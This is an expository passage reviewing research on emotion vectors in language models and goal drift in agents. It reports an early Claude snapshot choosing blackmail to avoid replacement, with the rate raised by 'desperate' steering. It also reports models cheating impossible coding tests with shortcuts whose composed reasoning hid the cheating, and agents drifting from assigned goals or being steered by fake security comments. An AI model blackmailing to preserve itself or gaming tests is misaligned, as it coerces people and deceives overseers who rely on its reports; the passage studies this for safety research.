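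These calculations assume that the robot evaluates a change to its signal the same way it evaluates any other action. The coping processes in EMA revise beliefs without this evaluation. A robot that used wishful thinking to cope with a slippery corridor could come to believe that the corridor was safe every night, and would then average 2 points instead of 9.4.

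## Emotion representations and goal drift in language-model agents

Designers programmed appraisals or emotions into the agents in earlier sections, but language models may acquire something similar from training. A model that learns to predict human writing has to anticipate what a frightened or angry character will do next, and representing the character's emotion helps it do so. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its behaviour. That effect alone does not establish that they cause goal drift on long tasks.

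### How the researchers found the vectors

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer before predicting the next token. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept.

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories in all. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

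v = (average activation in its stories) − (average activation across all the emotions)

They then removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral texts differ from one another, since these have little to do with emotion.

Suppose the activations were only two numbers. If stories about desperation average (5, 2) and all stories average (3, 2), the vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number carries information about desperation. Researchers can measure the signal in a new text by how far its activations extend in that direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strength relative to the usual length of the activations. If that length is 4, a strength of 0.5 adds 2 to the first number.

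The vectors respond to meaning, not just wording. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose changes. According to Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose approaches a dangerous level.

### Steering the model's preferences

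The researchers next listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair, presented in both orders. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They also measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about each activity, then steered the model as it read about half of the activities.

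| Vector | Correlation with preference | Average change in Elo from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 0.71 | +212 |
| Hostile | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an option's chance of beating a previously equal option from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points lowers it from 50% to 15%. The researchers steered with 35 vectors, and the more strongly a vector correlated with preference, the more steering with it shifted preference (r = 0.85).

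Like κ in the model of incentive salience, steering immediately changes how attractive an option is, without new learning. However, the language model was only answering questions about hypothetical activities. Steering may also have changed how it interpreted an activity, much as adding an adjective to the description would.

### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

Two other experiments measured behaviour that matters more for safety. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released model rarely does.

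The "desperate" vector was most active when the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

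The other experiment used coding tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, so it passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

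| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | More | More |
| Towards "calm" | Less | Less |
| Away from "calm" | More, with extreme language | More, with outbursts in the text |
| Towards "angry" | More at moderate strength; at high strength, the model tells the whole company about the affair | Not reported |
| Away from "nervous" | More | Not reported |
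| Towards "happy" or "sad" | Less | Not reported |

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points to the last row. If unpleasant emotion in general caused blackmail, "happy" and "sad" should have had opposite effects, but they did not. The increase seems to depend on something more specific to desperation, perhaps urgency.

Cheating on the coding tasks is not goal drift in the usual sense. The designer's objective was a working function, but the reward was for passing a test, and this mismatch existed before any steering. Desperation made the model more likely to pursue the reward at the expense of the objective. This change also occurred within a single task, whereas drift develops gradually.

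The effect was sometimes invisible in the model's writing. Steering the model away from calm made it write in capitals and openly wonder whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering it towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but its reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors themselves, so that a spike in desperation could prompt a closer look at the model's output.

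### Local signals and hidden traces

Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, but not how much the vector contributes when nobody intervenes. Strong steering may also produce activations that would never occur naturally. The fall to 0% doesn't show how much desperation contributes either, because adding calm is not the same as removing whatever desperation was there. To measure the natural contribution, researchers would have to hold the "desperate" signal at its normal level in runs where it would otherwise have risen.

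The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, whoever it belongs to. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. They do not record a lasting mood, whereas the Soar agent's mood carried over from one decision to the next. In one test, the vectors' activity at the end of a user's message had almost no correlation with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11).

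A model can still attend to earlier tokens, so an emotion could have a delayed effect. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this in seven open-weight models. Without steering, each model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the finished text back through the model, steering the model towards pleasant or unpleasant emotion only on the passages about one zone. They then switched off the steering and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

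Their measure was the change in

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

where p is the probability the model gives to choosing each zone. If steering raises m from 0 to 0.5, for example, the steered zone's chance rises from 50% to 62%. The text was the same in every condition, so any change had to come from the model's cache, the stored results of its earlier computations. In five of the seven models, more pleasant steering made the zone more attractive.

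This is evidence that an emotional signal can affect a later choice without leaving a trace in the text. But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and the model also expected a stranger to prefer the same zone, so it seems to have stored the emotion as a fact about the zone rather than as its own mood. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) makes a related distinction between using emotion representations, for which steering is good evidence, and having a lasting character, which would also require emotional episodes to build up into a history.

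Berg and Kaiser also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering. It regularly removed unpleasant steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It did not tend to give itself pleasant steering, which an agent that maximised a feeling would do.

### Replications and other studies of emotion

The arrangement of the vectors has replicated well in other models. In Claude, the vectors' positions along the direction in which they differ most correlate with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation with intensity ratings was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

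*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a similar arrangement in Gemma-2-27B before any training as an assistant, which suggests that the arrangement comes from learning to predict text. At least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that don't express a concept. Even when a text contained the emotion's name, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time. A vector's single most active token is therefore a poor guide to what the vector represents, though models may store information about a passage on tokens that don't express a concept.

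The effect on blackmail has less independent support. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a test in Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs. Steering the model along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered that rate. A different direction predicted whether the model would blackmail but could not be used to control the rate, so a signal can be useful for monitoring a model without being useful for steering it.

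Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also contain measurements related to emotion. According to Berg and Kaiser, these include interviews with the models and the models' ratings of their own states. Anthropic cautions that such answers may mainly reflect training.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) induced emotion with text instead of steering. They tested models on the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994 to study patients with damage to the front of the brain. A player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall, while the other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. Before the game, the researchers had each model imagine a scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger or happiness,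 and the scene stayed in the model's context.

On average, the induced emotions had no significant effect on how well the agents learned to choose the better decks. The effects of inducing anger differed between models. With the simplest agent design, Qwen2.5-7B first chose the same deck three times in a row about 11 rounds earlier with induced anger than in the neutral condition. GPT-oss-20b took longer to do so with induced anger. Neither change reliably affected later scores.

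This result is only weak evidence that emotion doesn't matter. With 18 runs per condition, usually only large effects can be detected. The models were also small, and a single scene followed by 100 rounds of feedback may be too mild. If emotion representations are mostly local, the effect of such a scene should fade. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues compared many combinations of models and agent designs, so some of the effects of anger may be due to chance.

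In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along dimensions of pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. They report that stronger emotion did not always have a stronger effect, and that emotional biases built up over an agent's successive decisions. This could resemble goal drift, but their tests measured how well agents plan, decide and carry out tasks, not whether they keep to an assigned goal. *Under Pressure* (2026) steered small models towards or away from a shortcut, but used only four prompts and describes this part of the study as a pilot.

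Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues that is closer to the earlier work on appraisal. They trained a small model to find its way through a maze, then compared its activations on successful and failed runs. The resulting direction in activation space also tracked success and failure on unrelated maths problems. Steering the model towards the failure end of this direction made it backtrack and refuse more often and lowered its confidence in its answers. Similarly, the Soar agent was more likely to give up when its appraisals were negative.

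The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to calling any of this emotion. They argue that fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as an episode lasts, while Claude's emotion vectors only change what the model writes. They are right that the Anthropic experiments do not show similar changes in the model's attention or decision-making. But their claim that no such changes occur is too strong, because what a language model attends to depends on its activations, which steering changes. Researchers could test this by measuring whether steering a model towards "desperate" makes it pay less attention to its original instructions.

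### Measuring drift by action and inaction

To measure goal drift, researchers need a task in which every action clearly serves either the assigned goal or a competing one. In the share-trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, some shares fit the goal of high profits and others fit the goal of low emissions. The agent's drift through action is

φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the proportion of the available money that the agent invests in shares that fit its goal. The baseline is a run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent invests 80% of its money in the right shares in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra proportion of the final portfolio that the agent leaves in the wrong shares. If that proportion is 35% in the test and 5% in the baseline, the score is 0.3. Negative scores count as zero.

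In one version, agents received emails and news stories that contained arguments for the competing goal but no orders to change. Drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply told the agents to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their only goal greatly reduced drift. The most effective messages appealed to values that models learn in training, such as helpfulness. Some, for example, included the argument that higher profits would help pensioners.

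In the version with a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing that goal for 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, so the agents were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions could not explain much of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random characters. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern appears in the conversation history.

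The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The drift score can't distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning. An agent that imitates nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it scores as drifting even though it isn't pursuing the competing goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* similarly criticizes overall drift scores and proposes a check that rejects runs in which the machinery has malfunctioned.

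### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon and colleagues measured drift from the agent's current holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

An agent with $70 million in the right shares and $30 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If an agent has invested all its money, its score is the proportion in the wrong shares. Uninvested money counts as half drift, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5.

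Unlike the earlier measure of action, this one allows a full recovery. Suppose an agent receives $1 million at each of ten steps. It buys the wrong shares for five steps, then sells them for what it paid and buys only the right ones. Counting the sale proceeds, it had $15 million to invest and put $10 million of that into the right shares. If the baseline agent always buys the right shares, the earlier measure gives a score of 0.33, while the newer one gives 0 at the end.

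Under direct pressure over 30 steps, all the newer models except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift from the goal of maximising profit. Each model then took over from a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued for another ten steps.

| Model | Under direct pressure | After taking over the drifting run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Practically no drift | Consistently returned to the goal |
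| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning versions | Practically no drift | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard versions | Practically no drift | Continued the drift and usually increased it |

Forgetting the goal is an unlikely explanation for the drift, because the original instructions were still in the text and some models correctly identified their goal while failing to follow it. A general tendency to obey the original instructions also doesn't explain which models resisted drift. When a user openly contradicted those instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the original ones. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it readily inherited drift.

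Part of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. All the models in the takeover test also inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the ten repetitions show how consistently a model responds to that run, but not how it would respond to others.

The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent orders a queue of patients. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths create pressure to put the sickest first. Drift is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. In a queue ordered uninsured, insured, insured, uninsured, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order, so drift is 0.5.

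Most models recovered better here than in the trading simulation. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a run that had drifted under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio. Low drift isn't always desirable, however, because an agent with a perfect score on this test would make a dying patient wait behind an insured one with a minor injury.

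*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that models' own values affect which way they drift. Coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. An attacker could exploit this bias by adding code comments that describe a made-up security problem. Violations tended to increase as a run went on.

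Agents on long tasks may also compress their records to save space. *The Horizon Gap* describes this as another source of drift, because compression can silently remove information. If compression removes the goal, the agent can't return to that goal, however well it resists pressure.

### Do emotion representations explain drift?

One possible explanation of drift connects these two lines of research: repeated failures and urgent messages make a "desperate" representation more active, which makes shortcuts more likely, and the shortcuts gradually lead the agent away from its goal. Researchers have observed the first step in coding tasks and tested the second by steering. The third step is an inference, because the coding and blackmail experiments did not measure drift over long runs and the trading experiments did not measure emotion.

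The trading results mostly favour imitation as the explanation for goal drift. Newer models received urgent messages for 30 steps without drifting, but they drifted when their record contained another agent's bad trades, so emotional pressure alone was not enough. Failing to sell old shares also looks more like inertia than desperation.

Emotion could still play a role despite these results. In the trading simulation, agents that drift receive messages praising their new direction. The record a model inherits from GPT-4o mini could therefore differ from a normal one in emotional tone as well as in trades, and the model might continue the drift because the praise makes it look like a success. Emotion may also matter more in tasks where an agent fails repeatedly, such as the impossible coding tasks, than in a simulation where it can always buy the right shares.

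### An experiment that would join the two

Researchers could test the connection by measuring and controlling emotion vectors during a drift experiment. Qwen3-235B would be a suitable model because it inherits drift and researchers can inspect its activations. The experiment could have four parts.

1. Run the model with its own record and with an inherited one, and measure the emotion vectors just before each trade. If emotion contributes to drift, their activity should help predict the next change in drift, even after accounting for the trades already in the record.
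2. Repeat the inherited runs while holding the "desperate" signal at its normal level. As a control, make equally large changes in random directions.
3. Remove the praise and the urgent messages from the inherited record but keep the trades. In another version, keep the messages and replace the bad trades with good ones.
4. Steer the model towards desperation for the first ten steps of a normal run, then stop and see whether it returns to its goal.

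For the second part, if v is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, h is the activation and c is the normal strength of the signal, the change would be

h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

The middle term removes any desperation signal present, and the last term restores it to its normal level. This tests how much the signal naturally contributes, which ordinary steering does not. The researchers should repeat the test for other emotions, since praise might act through pride or happiness.

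| Test | If emotion causes the drift | If imitation causes the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the emotion signal at its normal level | Drift falls | Drift stays the same |
| Remove the emotional messages, keep the bad trades | Drift falls | Drift stays the same |
| Keep the emotional messages, replace the bad trades | Drift remains | Drift falls |

The fourth part would help distinguish capture from drift. If the agent returned to its goal as soon as the steering stopped, the signal had captured it. If the agent kept drifting, it might be imitating its own bad trades, or the steering might have left a hidden trace. The researchers could separate these causes with Berg and Kaiser's method, which runs the same text through the model again without steering. Any drift that remained would come from the text, and the rest from the trace.

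The researchers would also have to check that the altered model could still use its trading tools, because an agent that couldn't would be scored as drifting. They would need more runs than the earlier studies used. If drift averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a fall to 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 35 runs per condition. The runs should start from many different inherited records, since a single record may have peculiarities unrelated to emotion.
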